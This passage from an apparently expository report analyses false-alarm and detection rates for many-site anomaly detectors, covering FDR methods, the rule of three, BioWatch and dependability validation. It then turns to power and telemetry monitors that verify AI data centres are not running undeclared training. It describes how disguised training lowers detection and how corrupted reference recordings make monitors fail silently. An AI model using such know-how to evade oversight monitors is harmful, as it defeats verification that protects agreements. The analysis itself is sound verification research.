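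Dandapanthula and Ramdas found the same problem in simulations of 100 data streams over 400 observations. One established method kept the FDR at 5% at any time fixed in advance. But when no stream changed and the researchers stopped at the first alarm, 91% of runs ended in a false report. They also proved that no adjustment can fully solve this. Any procedure with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if no stream ever changes. Stopping at that alarm gives a report that is entirely false, so the worst-case FDR is 100%.

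Their alternative is to limit the FDR divided by the expected monitoring time, which they call "error over patience", so the allowed FDR rises in proportion to that time. They run an e-detector on each stream and flag r streams when each of their values is at least K/(αr), where α now limits error over patience. They compared this with a Bonferroni version, which always requires K/α, and with separate detectors that ignore the number of streams. In each run with changes, 10 or 50 of the 100 streams shifted by half a standard deviation.

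| Method | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Observations to identify 80% of 10 changes | Observations to identify 80% of 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni version | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg version | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg version was 18% faster than Bonferroni when a tenth of the streams changed and 31% faster when half did. With one changed site in 300, the two thresholds are identical, so the advantage disappears.

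Online procedures control the FDR over a sequence of tests instead of a batch. In alpha-investing, the oldest family, the detector starts with a small error budget, uses some of it on each test and gains more whenever it makes a discovery. *e-GAI* (2025) develops a version that uses e-values. These procedures work well when discoveries are frequent, but the fleet makes about five million decisions for every real event, so its budget would nearly run out between discoveries.

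By a rough calculation, keeping false alarms to 10% of all alarms requires an α of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the simple model, with each event limited to one decision. At that α, the detector catches only 14% of events. The fleet would have about one false alarm every 11 years and miss about five of its six events each year. No rule for dividing up the error budget can improve much on this, because each decision is based on too little evidence.

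A Bayesian procedure can use the event rate if it is known. Halme and Koivunen explain that flagging a site whenever its probability of having changed exceeds a common threshold keeps the FDR below a chosen limit, averaged over the assumed event rate. But the assumed rate has to be about right. In simulations by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, one Bayesian method used a 50% prior probability that each stream would change at some point. When no streams changed, 95% of its runs ended in a false report.

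### Pooling evidence from many sites

Monitoring many sites can help when one cause affects them all. Suppose an attacker or a spreading fault raises the scores at all 300 sites by 0.2 standard deviations. CUSUM at a single site, set for one false alarm a century, would take almost three days to detect the shift. If noise at the sites is independent, a CUSUM that adds up the evidence from all of them gains 300 times as much evidence per round and would detect the shift in about 15 minutes, with only one false alarm a century for the whole fleet.

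An alarm from pooled data doesn't identify the affected sites. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that pooled methods usually raised an alarm sooner than methods that identify the changed streams, particularly when many had changed. The best way to pool depends on how many streams have changed. In a comparison by Halme and Koivunen with 100 streams, the methods that were fastest when one stream changed lost their advantage as more streams were affected.

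Pooling also makes disturbances shared across sites more likely to cause false alarms. A heatwave that raises every site's score by 0.2 standard deviations would matter little at any one site, but the pooled test can't distinguish it from the attack and would sound an alarm within 15 minutes. An operator who uses a pooled test has to measure how scores at different sites move together on days without an attack, including some during heatwaves.

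## Can a low enough error rate be demonstrated?

A buyer can check a vendor's promised α only by running the detector on quiet data and counting the false alarms, and a trial with no false alarms is good evidence only if it includes enough decisions. Suppose the vendor promises 10⁻⁷ and the buyer runs a three-month trial at five sites, which gives 131,400 decisions. Even if the true α is ten times higher than promised, the trial has an 88% chance of ending without a false alarm.

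### The rule of three

After n independent decisions on quiet data without a false alarm, the usual 95% upper bound on α is the value at which such a clean run has only a 5% chance:

$$(1-\alpha)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the five-site trial, it gives an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Even if that trial produced no false alarms, the 300 sites in the running example could still produce about 720 a year.

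Showing that α is below 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million decisions without a false alarm. One site would need 285 years to make that many, but the whole fleet makes them in 347 days. The rule also works with time in place of decisions, so showing that a fleet averages less than one false alarm a year takes three years without any.

A detector that only just meets the requirement will probably fail such a test. With α at exactly 10⁻⁷, it has a 5% chance of completing 30 million decisions without a false alarm. For a 90% chance of passing, α has to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 28 times lower than the buyer required. The buyer can allow for some false alarms by testing longer. Demonstrating the same bound takes 47 million decisions with one false alarm and 63 million with two.

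The rule assumes independent decisions under unchanging conditions. A year of data from 300 sites contains as many decisions as 300 years from one site, but it covers only one winter and one year's software updates. One year without errors is therefore weak evidence against rare failures that affect many sites at once, such as the faulty update in the earlier example.

Engineers who have recordings can test a detector on them instead of waiting for live data. At a tenth of a second per decision, one computer could make 30 million decisions in 35 days. But at the running example's event rate, 285 site-years of recordings would also contain about six real events. A working detector should flag most of these, so somebody has to check whether each flag was right. A good detector would fail the test if the checker mistook one real event for a false alarm, and a bad detector could pass if the checker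 mistook a false alarm for a real event.

### Detection takes fewer trials, but they are rarer

The same reasoning applies to the detection rate. If a detector catches n events in a row, the 95% lower bound on d is the value at which dⁿ is 5%:

| Detection rate to show | Events caught in a row | Time at six events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 5 years |
| 95% | 59 | 10 years |
| 99% | 299 | 50 years |
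| 99.9% | 2,995 | 500 years |

The fleet can demonstrate an α of 10⁻⁷ in under a year but needs ten years to demonstrate a d of 95%, even though demonstrating that α takes about 500,000 times as many trials. One miss would raise the number of events needed from 59 to 93, which would take more than 15 years to collect. These times also assume that every miss is discovered, which is unlikely because of the verification bias described earlier.

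Testing with staged events is much faster. If engineers stage one a month at every site, they will have 59 across the fleet in six days. But the result applies only to events like the staged ones. If 10% of real events are of a kind nobody thought to stage, and the detector misses all of those but catches 99% of the rest, its true detection rate is 89%. Staging more events of the familiar kinds would not reveal this.

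### BioWatch and the rate without a unit

The US programme BioWatch had both problems. It began in 2003, two years after anthrax letters killed five people, to give early warning of a biological attack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in *Biosurveillance* (2015). About 600 collectors in more than 30 cities drew air through filters, which staff took to laboratories, usually once a day. The laboratories looked for DNA from five dangerous agents and ran further tests on any positive sample. If these were also positive, they declared an alarm, 12 to 36 hours after the agent had reached the filter.

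Between 2003 and 2014 there were 149 such alarms, and none was linked to an attack. Most came from tests for the bacterium that causes tularaemia, which also reacted to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Scientists had never had a reason to check how common that relative was. With 600 filters a day, 149 alarms in 12 years is roughly one per 18,000 samples, an α of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That rate would look excellent in a laboratory test, but the precision was zero because no alarm came from a real attack.

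After the programme adopted stricter criteria and more specific tests in 2011 and 2012, there were no alarms in 2013 or 2014. By the rule of three, two years without an alarm show only that the average is below 1.5 a year, with 95% confidence. This assumes a steady rate, but GAO points to large, unexplained swings in earlier years, from four alarms in 2005 to 31 in 2007.

Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was trying to buy a successor, Generation-3, which would analyse the air inside the collector every four to six hours. One of its five key requirements was a false-positive probability of at most 10⁻⁷. As GAO notes, the requirement didn't specify whether this was per detection cycle, per period of time or per something else. The table shows how much the choice matters for 600 detectors that each test for five agents six times a day:

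| If 10⁻⁷ is the rate per | False alarms per year | Average gap between them | Clean operation needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for one agent | 0.66 | 18 months | 4.6 years |
| Cycle of five tests | 0.13 | 7.6 years | 23 years |
| Detector-day | 0.022 | 46 years | 137 years |
| Detector-year | 0.00006 | 17,000 years | 50,000 years |

The strictest interpretation is more than 10,000 times as demanding as the loosest. DHS also planned to quadruple the number of detectors, which would quadruple the false alarms under any of these interpretations.

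The trials fell far short of all these standards. Twelve candidate detectors ran in Chicago for 14 weeks, or about 7,000 cycles at six per detector per day. They produced no false positives, but that result is compatible with up to 560 a year from 600 detectors. Two laboratory studies tested the system only 20 and 15 times per agent, too few to rule out false-positive rates of 14% and 18%, respectively, even if every result was correct. DHS nonetheless concluded that pollutants in the air did not raise the false-positive rate. GAO says the data did not support that conclusion.

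In an earlier report, from 2012, GAO estimated that measuring the rate with 95% confidence would take 33.5 years. The report doesn't show the calculation, but 600 detectors testing every six hours would need about 34 years if 10⁻⁷ were the rate per cycle, so GAO probably treated it that way.

DHS officials replied that validating the rate by experiment was impossible, and that testing had to be balanced against cost, schedule and national security needs. Their objection was reasonable, since no affordable trial could have verified the rate, but a requirement that nobody can test doesn't protect the buyer. GAO suggested using other measures or dropping the rate from the key requirements. By 2012 the programme had dropped it from the key requirements but kept it as an ordinary one.

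Testing for misses was no easier. Testers could not release anthrax in a city to see whether the system detected it, and no chamber existed for testing the whole system with live agents, so they had to use killed organisms or harmless substitutes. To check whether pollution interfered with the analysis, they used a mixture of residue from filters in several places. Mixing the residue diluted the metallic brake dust found in subways, and the detectors later malfunctioned most often on underground platforms in Chicago.

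The existing system's positive controls had a similar weakness. According to the National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018), laboratories analysed spiked filters every day to check their tests. Until 2015 the filters could carry killed versions of the real agents, but after a live agent was shipped by mistake, the programme switched to substitutes made with pieces of DNA. Molly Isbell, who coordinated the quality programme, called the substitutes an imperfect solution because they don't represent what a laboratory would see in an attack.

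DHS cancelled Generation-3 in April 2014. In *Biosurveillance*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Currie (2014) reports that officials cited the budget, the readiness of the technology and the cost of running it, among other reasons. An analysis of alternatives had also not shown enough benefit to justify replacing the old system. The estimated cost had risen from $2.1 billion to $3.8 billion, or to $5.8 billion with an allowance for risk that the earlier estimate did not include. The officials didn't list the unproven false-positive rate as a separate reason, though it may have contributed to their doubts about readiness.

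The older system stayed in use. In 2015 GAO recommended that DHS establish what the system could detect before upgrading it, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented. New York's public health laboratory alone tests more than 27,000 BioWatch samples a year, and an alarm could close subway stations and start a mass distribution of antibiotics. The laboratory's director told the National Academies workshop that the city had no room for a false positive. Yet it would take 30 years without a false positive to show that the city averages less than one a decade.

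### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier, with far stricter requirements. A common one for passenger aircraft allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They worry that nobody can show that complex software meets it.

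They ask what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Using Bayes' theorem and a prior distribution that represents ignorance, they find that the chance of running for a further time t without failure is

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after one year without failure there is an even chance of another. For an even chance of running 10⁹ hours without failure, the observer would first need to see 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

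In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies run together would take 114 years to produce one.

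Both papers also reject the obvious shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as testing reveals it and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an experiment on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

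Another shortcut is to test parts separately and multiply the results. Suppose a site has two detectors, either of which can sound the alarm, and tests show that one catches at least 95% of events and the other at least 99%. Those tests take 59 + 299 = 358 events. If the detectors miss events independently, together they miss at most one in 2,000. Showing that directly would take 5,990 events. But the saving depends entirely on independence, which real detectors often lack. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming it at very low failure rates, because testing for joint failures takes as long as testing the combined system.

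These arguments apply only partly to a fleet of detectors. An α of 10⁻⁷ with a decision every five minutes gives about 10⁻⁶ false alarms per site-hour, and the fleet accumulates 2.6 million site-hours a year. Butler and Finelli classify failure rates of that size as "moderate" and accept that testing can work for slow systems that a computer can run much faster than real time. False alarms are also rarely catastrophic, so an operator can deploy the detector first and measure α in use. Measuring the miss rate that way is much harder to justify, because every miss counted is a real event that the detector failed to catch.

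In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the debate and object to people quoting their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt is now whether the test set-up is trustworthy and judges the outputs correctly. For a detector, this includes the question of who decided that the test recordings were quiet.

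### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers need less testing if they already have good reasons to expect a low α, such as a simple design or a good record for similar products. But standard Bayesian methods require a full prior distribution, with a probability for every possible α, and few engineers could defend one.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for much less. They might say only that, before testing, they have confidence θ that α is at most some very low value ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. If p is the required rate, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a detector fails the requirement but has the best chance of passing the test. After n clean decisions,

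$$P(\alpha\le p) \ge \frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)e^{-np}}$$

The table shows how many clean decisions it takes to be 95% confident that α is at most 10⁻⁷, with ε set at 10⁻⁸:

| Confidence before testing that α ≤ 10⁻⁸ | Clean decisions needed | Site-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million | 543 |
| 50% | 33 million | 311 |
| 80% | 17 million | 165 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 79 |
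| 95% | None | 0 |

Strong prior confidence can cut the testing by about three-quarters compared with the rule of three, while weak confidence does not reduce it. The prior confidence must also be in an error rate lower than the required one. If engineers can say only that they are 90% sure α is at most 10⁻⁷, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs without an error, because α could be just above 10⁻⁷ whenever they are wrong.

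The hard part is justifying the 90%. If a team's methods have succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other information, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance of success next time as

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier detectors, all with an α of 10⁻⁸ or less. By the rule of three, showing this for each earlier detector would take 300 million decisions without an error, ten times as many as testing the new detector directly.

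The method is more promising for simple systems. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development and mathematical proof are evidence that software has no faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. For a short program that compares a reading with a fixed limit, a high "probability of perfection" may be reasonable, and ε can then be zero. A learned detector seems unlikely to justify the same claim, because some unusual but harmless data will almost certainly produce a high score.

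### What an update does to old evidence

All of this evidence is about one version of a detector. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. They think operation can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired system runs for a long time. Retraining is a bigger change than most repairs, because it can alter the score of every input.

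If each new version has to start from nothing, frequent updates limit what live use can ever show. For the running example, with no false alarms at all:

| Time between updates | Lowest upper bound on α | False alarms per year still possible | Real events per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 | 6 |
| 3 months | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 36 | 0.5 |
| 1 week | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 156 | 0.1 |

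Ignoring all evidence from before an update is too pessimistic if updates are small and earlier ones went well. But the record of past updates doesn't justify much confidence. After 12 good monthly updates in a row, the formula used for a team's earlier products gives a 93% chance that the next update will be good, and only a 52% chance that the next 12 all will be.

Replaying old recordings through the new version can recover much of the evidence about α. The recordings must not have been part of its training data, since a model trained on its past false alarms may avoid repeating them but still produce new ones. Engineers also can't keep trying versions until one passes. If they test 20 versions that each have an α of exactly 10⁻⁷, the chance that at least one gets through 30 million decisions without a false alarm is 64%.

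Replay recovers less of the evidence about d, because the fleet records only six real events a year. Ten years of recordings would contain about 60, just enough to show that d is at least 95% if the new version detects them all. Events used for testing must also be kept out of training, where they might have improved the detector.

Test results can also become outdated when the detector stays the same, because its scores can drift, as they did in the London mammography study. An operator who relies on old tests therefore needs evidence that current data still resemble the data from those tests.

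### What the safety standards ask for

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions into four levels. A function that acts only when called upon must fail less than one time in 10 to meet the lowest level, and less than one time in 10,000 to meet the highest. The running example's detector, which misses 5% of events, could meet only the lowest. To demonstrate the highest level by testing alone, a detector would have to catch about 30,000 events in a row.

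*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at the highest level. Because very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way, the standard also recommends development practices, which are stricter at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the standard's users still did not agree on what reliability someone could claim after following these practices.

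For AI, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The report gives guidance and contains no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out, so a detector can't pass or fail it.

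Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. The third was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a buyer who wants a particular α or d has to write it into the contract, along with its unit and the test for whether the detector meets it.

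Guarding an AI system with a conventional safety function is attractive because most of the evidence for safety can then come from the simpler part. Engineers can inspect a fixed limit on temperature or pressure line by line, and retraining a model doesn't change it. But the limit protects only against events that cross it, and most of the milder attacks in Blakely's tests did not.

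## What would this mean for monitoring AI data centres?

Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI models, with sensors at data centres to check that operators comply. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer questions. Both run on the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so inspectors can't tell from the hardware alone whether a data centre is training a model or running inference.

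*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how checks on AI data centres could work. Operators would declare what they use their chips for, and verifiers would confirm that the declarations are correct and that nothing else is running. One of the six methods it discusses is attaching sensors, such as power meters, outside the chips. The verifier would control the sensors, so their readings wouldn't depend on the operator's software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include monitoring devices outside the chips.

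Learned detectors would have to read these sensors day and night. Here an event is undeclared training, and a false alarm is an alarm on declared work. The detector would have many more chances to catch each violation than the one in the running example, because Baker and colleagues are concerned with activities that use thousands of chips for several months. But a false alarm would put a company or government under suspicion of breaking a treaty.

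Such monitoring covers only known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as training needs less computing power, the search for hidden data centres will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

### From 98% accuracy to a yearly alarm count

Two studies from 2026 report high accuracy at telling training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that GPUs report, such as temperature and power draw. The study collected about 117 GPU-hours of data from nine GPU models, and its classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a clamp-on probe to measure current in the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. It sorted 930 five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.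 Detection falls when operators disguise their work, to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test.

Rahman and Tajdari also report a false-positive rate of 3.06%. At a site that does no training, every error is a false positive, so the classifier's accuracy would be 96.9%. The 98.2% accuracy comes from a test in which about 65% of windows were training, judging by the other published rates. With one decision every 30 seconds at such a site, a 3.06% false-positive rate means about 88 false alarms a day for one GPU and 9.65 million a year for 300 GPUs.

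They suggest that a regulator looking for covert training might prefer a more sensitive threshold and accept more false positives. That could suit a short check of a few suspicious GPUs. But continuous monitoring would already produce an unmanageable number of false positives, and a more sensitive threshold would add to them.

Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy figure is even less informative about α. It implies about 28 errors in 930 recordings, of which 420, totalling 35 minutes, were of harmless work (inference or non-AI). α would be 6.7% if all 28 errors were harmless work classified as training, and zero if all were of other kinds, such as training classified as inference. At one decision every five seconds, one GPU could therefore produce anywhere from no wrong flags to about 420,000 a year. Even a perfect score on the 420 harmless recordings would have shown, by the rule of three, only that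 α was below about 0.7%, which allows 45,000 wrong flags a year.

An average error rate over many workloads can also hide large differences between them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used Gargiulo and Kulp's published method to fit classifiers to their recordings, then tested the classifiers on new recordings. One version, also fitted to examples of disguised training, never flagged a GPU that was generating text but flagged 100% of windows in which it was reading prompts. A version without those examples flagged 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows. Kimpson's equipment filtered the signal differently, which may explain part of the problem. Still, the same classifier could raise no false alarms at one data centre and constant false alarms at another, depending on whether their GPUs mostly generate text or read prompts.

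Kimpson also fitted a classifier of this design to the GPU it would monitor, then ran it continuously. It raised no alarms in the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle, but three in 28.5 minutes of declared text generation.

### A continuous test on one GPU

Kimpson's main test used a different approach, the signature check, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The detector learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. While recording the signal, inspectors would need temporary access to the operator's code to be sure what the chips are doing.

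Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The monitor scored a five-second window every second and started an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. On the test day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the rest was three seconds.

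The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, one GPU would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, and 300 GPUs would produce about 298,000. That is more than nine times as many as the fleet in the running example. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 28 full-time staff.

This rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. If false alarms are independent, the 95% range for 300 GPUs is about 7,500 to 1.7 million false alarms a year. The GPU was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm sounded, whereas a commercial data centre is presumably busy most of the time. The test day included only 0.475 hours of declared text generation and no declared prompt reading. No alarms sounded during the text generation, but this shows only that the rate during such work is below 6.3 an hour, or 16.6 million a year for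 300 GPUs.

More recordings would narrow this range quickly. Showing that a GPU generating text causes less than one false alarm a year on average takes three GPU-years of recordings with no false alarms, which 300 GPUs could supply in under four days. Inspectors would only need to be sure that the GPUs did only declared work during that time.

The number of monitors is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt data centre with roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used type of GPU. If each GPU had its own monitor, with the same rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a single site would have a false alarm about every three seconds.

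But verifiers of an agreement about runs on thousands of chips don't need to respond to every alarm from one GPU. They could monitor 100 randomly chosen GPUs at a site and respond only if at least ten showed an alarm at once. A training run on 30% of the site's chips would trigger alarms on about 30 of the 100. If each monitor showed a false alarm 0.1% of the time, the top of Kimpson's range for idling, and the false alarms were independent, ten would practically never coincide. However, a software update that changed the signal on every GPU could still set off all 100 alarms. A study of one GPU can't show how often false alarms coincide.

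Verifiers could also wait much longer before raising an alarm. The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson required five flagged windows in a row. A delay of hours would hardly matter for a training run that lasts months.

### Loud and silent failures

The signature check uses recordings of declared work both to fit the model and to set the threshold. Kimpson changed these recordings to see how the monitor would fail. A loud failure causes alarms on declared work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses training and raises no alarms on declared work either.

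| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompt reading, idling | Text generation, idling | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | 164 began with an alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idling | All 188 missed | None |

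In the second row, neither set of recordings included an idle GPU, so the monitor scored idling as highly unusual and its alarm hardly ever stopped. This makes the monitor useless, although the failure is obvious. A count of alarms would understate the problem, because the monitor started only four separate alarms during more than eight hours of idling. Verifiers would need to track the share of time in alarm as well as the number of alarms.

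The third row shows a more dangerous failure. The model was again trained without idle recordings, but this time the threshold was set using them. Their high scores pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training, so the monitor missed every episode. Judged only by its false alarms, it looked slightly better than the working monitor.

Recordings that contain training can cause the same silent failure, so inspectors have to make sure no training takes place while they record. They can also test the monitor with a positive control, which is a period of known training. The working monitor flagged 100% of the windows of known training, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. But a monitor that passes an easy control can still miss hidden training. With one set of corrupted recordings, the monitor flagged over 99% of openly run training but none of a hidden run.

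Even honest recordings can go out of date within days. In an exploratory check, Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows from about four minutes of text generation. It flagged 11% of windows in the rest of the same run, but 29% of windows from the same work on other days. This reference was shorter than the main one and used a different flagging rule. The percentages also count flagged windows, not alarms. As a rough guide, if windows didn't overlap and each had an independent 29% chance of being flagged, the three-in-five rule would start a new alarm about every three minutes.

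Recording the reference over several days seems to help. With the main reference, which was recorded this way, the monitor flagged only 0.6% of text-generation windows on the test day. The rate for idle windows was less stable, at 0.1% on the test day and 9% on the next day, whose recordings Kimpson used to set the threshold. So either the test day, which the estimate of 298,000 false alarms a year is based on, was unusually quiet, or the day used to set the threshold was unusually noisy.

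Declared work will also change as operators adopt new models and software. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code again whenever an operator introduces work with a new signature. Until inspectors update the reference, the new work will set off alarms. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Those alarms were correct under the monitor's rule, but they would be nuisance alarms if the work turned out to be legitimate. If every month each of 300 sites started one new kind of legitimate work without first declaring it, there would be at least 3,600 nuisance alarms a year.

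### A day of evidence from each site

A single meter on a whole data centre avoids the need for thousands of monitors. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector for this approach on simulated power readings. During a large training run, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference for many users has no shared rhythm. The detector searches each five-minute window for a rhythm and can follow it as it speeds up or slows down. With α at 1%, it detected at least 96% of windows in which the operator was training openly.

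At that α, treating each flag as an alarm would give 300 sites 315,360 false alarms a year, as calculated earlier. The researchers instead used e-values to combine the windows from a whole day, aiming for at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per run. The 2,000 simulated runs without a violation produced three false alarms (0.15%).

With daily restarts at 300 sites, the target rate would produce about 110 false alarms a year and the observed rate about 164. The observed rate is based on only three false alarms, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 55 to 480 a year. Even 480 is several hundred times fewer than without combining.

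The drawback is a short delay in the alarm. If training began halfway through a typical quiet day and every window scored higher than all 5,000 comparison windows that contained no training, the alarm would sound after about 50 minutes.

Most alarms would still be false. If the 300 sites had six violations a year and all were detected, about 4% to 5% of alarms would be real. If they had only one violation in ten years, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A long violation should raise alarms day after day, so verifiers could wait for a second alarm. If false alarms are independent from day to day and their rate is at its target, requiring alarms on two consecutive days would leave about one false alarm every nine years across all 300 sites.

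Results from different days at a real site may well not be independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a persistent background could cause related false alarms for weeks. The detector responds to a rhythm whatever its source, and some harmless sources would be there every day. Bulk inference jobs, the GPUs' power-management systems and small training runs that the agreement allows can all produce rhythms. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments.

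The simulation is also a weak basis for predicting α at real sites. Its training part follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real power readings. Blakely found that detectors which did well on a simulated plant often failed on a real one.

Verifiers could set the threshold from each site's own data instead. Collecting 5,000 five-minute windows takes about 17 days, and inspectors would have to be confident that no training took place in that time. To show that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% a day, verifiers would then need 3,000 site-days without a false alarm, which would take ten days at 300 sites if the days are independent.

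### What should an alarm trigger?

An alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. In Kimpson's tests, hidden training, openly run training and non-AI work all had similar scores, so a higher score wasn't stronger evidence of training. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to inquire but doesn't establish that anyone has broken the rules. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says that anomalies normally have innocent causes and that follow-up is meant to determine their significance.

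Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous findings, from mild to severe. A verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate the facility more closely, for example by checking more of its chips. If doubts remained, it could ask to see more sensitive information, including the operator's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

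How well this works depends heavily on the number of alarms. Suppose that requests for clarification resolve 90% of alarms and closer investigation resolves 90% of the rest. Then 164 alarms a year would lead to about 16 investigations and one or two intrusive inspections, while 298,000 would lead to about 30,000 investigations and 3,000 inspections. For comparison, the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

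Intrusive inspections can also expose commercial and military secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see an operator's code might have to live on site and accept limits on contact with their home country. They leave open how often inspectors could investigate alarms and how much inspectors could see. A government might reasonably worry that a rival would use false alarms as an excuse to look at its code.

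A less intrusive check would be to rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. This would provide a different kind of evidence from a power reading. But Baker and colleagues say such checks still face unsolved technical problems, and the trusted computers would have to be built first.

Shutting chips down after every alarm would be hard to justify. With 164 false alarms and six violations a year, verifiers would stop about 27 compliant sites for each site that had broken the agreement. Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter states from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove. If most alarms are false, these penalties would fall mainly on states that had complied.

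False accusations could also weaken the agreement. A wrongly accused state might restrict inspectors' access or withdraw, and other members might dismiss a later alarm that was real. Baker and colleagues list the frequency of false alarms among the properties likely to decide whether states accept a verification system.

These risks are a good reason to keep the first steps routine and private. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent commissions that some arms-control researchers recommend, in which experts from the member states settle misunderstandings before they become accusations. Any public accusation could then rest on what investigators found or on a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues say an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation, but this is fair only if compliant operators can reasonably answer every request. At 164 false alarms a year, each of the 300 sites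 would have to explain one about every 22 months on average. At the rate in the GPU-current study, an operator would have to explain nearly three false alarms a day for every monitored GPU.
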